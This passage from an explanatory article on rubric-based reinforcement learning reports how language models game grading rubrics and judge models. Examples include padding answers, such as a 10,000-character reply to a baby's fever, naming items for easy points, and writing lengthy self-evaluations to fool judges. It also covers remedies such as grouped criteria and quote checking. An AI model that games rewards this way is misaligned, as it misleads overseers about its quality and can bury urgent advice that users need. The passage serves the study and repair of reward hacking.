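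| Model | Detailed criteria | Clinicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model trained with the weighted sum did better on the kind of criteria used in training, but its score on the clinicians' criteria fell by more than half. Its responses became four times as long. It answered the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the clinicians' two criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

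A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied both sets of criteria, so the verdicts are not clinicians' own. But when two judge models compared responses without a rubric, one chose the untrained model's response in 66% of cases and the other in 94%.

The weighted sum encourages this because a model can make up for a missing decision with easy points. In the Corn Laws rubric, a response can get $5/8$ without explaining anything if it names Peel and the League, mentions the opposition votes and notes that historians disagree. The response that explains the duties gets the same score.

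The researchers found this incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Their remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only if the response meets all of them:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k}$$

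Here $I_k$ is a group of criteria, and $\tilde{w}_k$ is the sum of the absolute values of their weights. $q_i$ is 1 if the response meets a criterion with a positive weight, or avoids the fault described by a criterion with a negative weight.

Suppose the first group contains the duties, the disagreement and the fault of treating the famine as the only cause, with a total weight of 7. The second group contains the two names and the opposition votes, with a total weight of 3. The response that explains the duties now gets 0.7, while the one that only lists names gets 0.3.

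The full method also gives each group of criteria a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. It raised the score on the clinicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, but the untrained model still scored much higher, at 54.1. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered about a third of the loss. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost nothing, so length was not the main cause.

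Imitation worked better than reinforcement learning here. The model trained on sample responses beat the weighted-sum model on HealthBench's detailed criteria and the untrained model on the clinicians' criteria. The sample responses may have come from a much stronger model, which would give imitation an unfair advantage over training with rubrics.

The harm also did not appear in every field. In writing, both judges preferred the model trained with rubrics in almost every comparison. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%, so it is hard to know whether the model improved at all.

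### Judges that are easy to satisfy

Rubrics can also stop providing a signal because they no longer distinguish between responses. In one run in *OPD Before RL*, all eight responses got full marks in 41.2% of the groups. One way to make the marking stricter is to have the judge quote the part of the response that meets each criterion and then check the quotation. This prevents a model from earning points by claiming to have met the rubric, but the judge still has to decide whether the quoted sentence is a good explanation.

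The choice of judge also affects the apparent gains. After the medical training in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same model family as the training judge accepted answers on nearly half of the clinicians' criteria where DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected them, up from about a quarter before training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work with similar findings, including models that wrote lengthy evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge.

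Developers can update a rubric when they notice such tricks, but *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that these updates only cover behaviour the model has already shown. Before training begins, its method simulates a model trying to exploit the rubric, then repairs the faults this exposes.

None of these repairs resolves how to check the hardest claim in the Corn Laws passage, that leaders should win over their parties before a crisis. A rubric could reward a response for repeating this advice, but that would only check agreement with the author. It could instead reward a response for supporting the advice with enough evidence, but the judge model would then have to decide whether one case from 1846 is enough.
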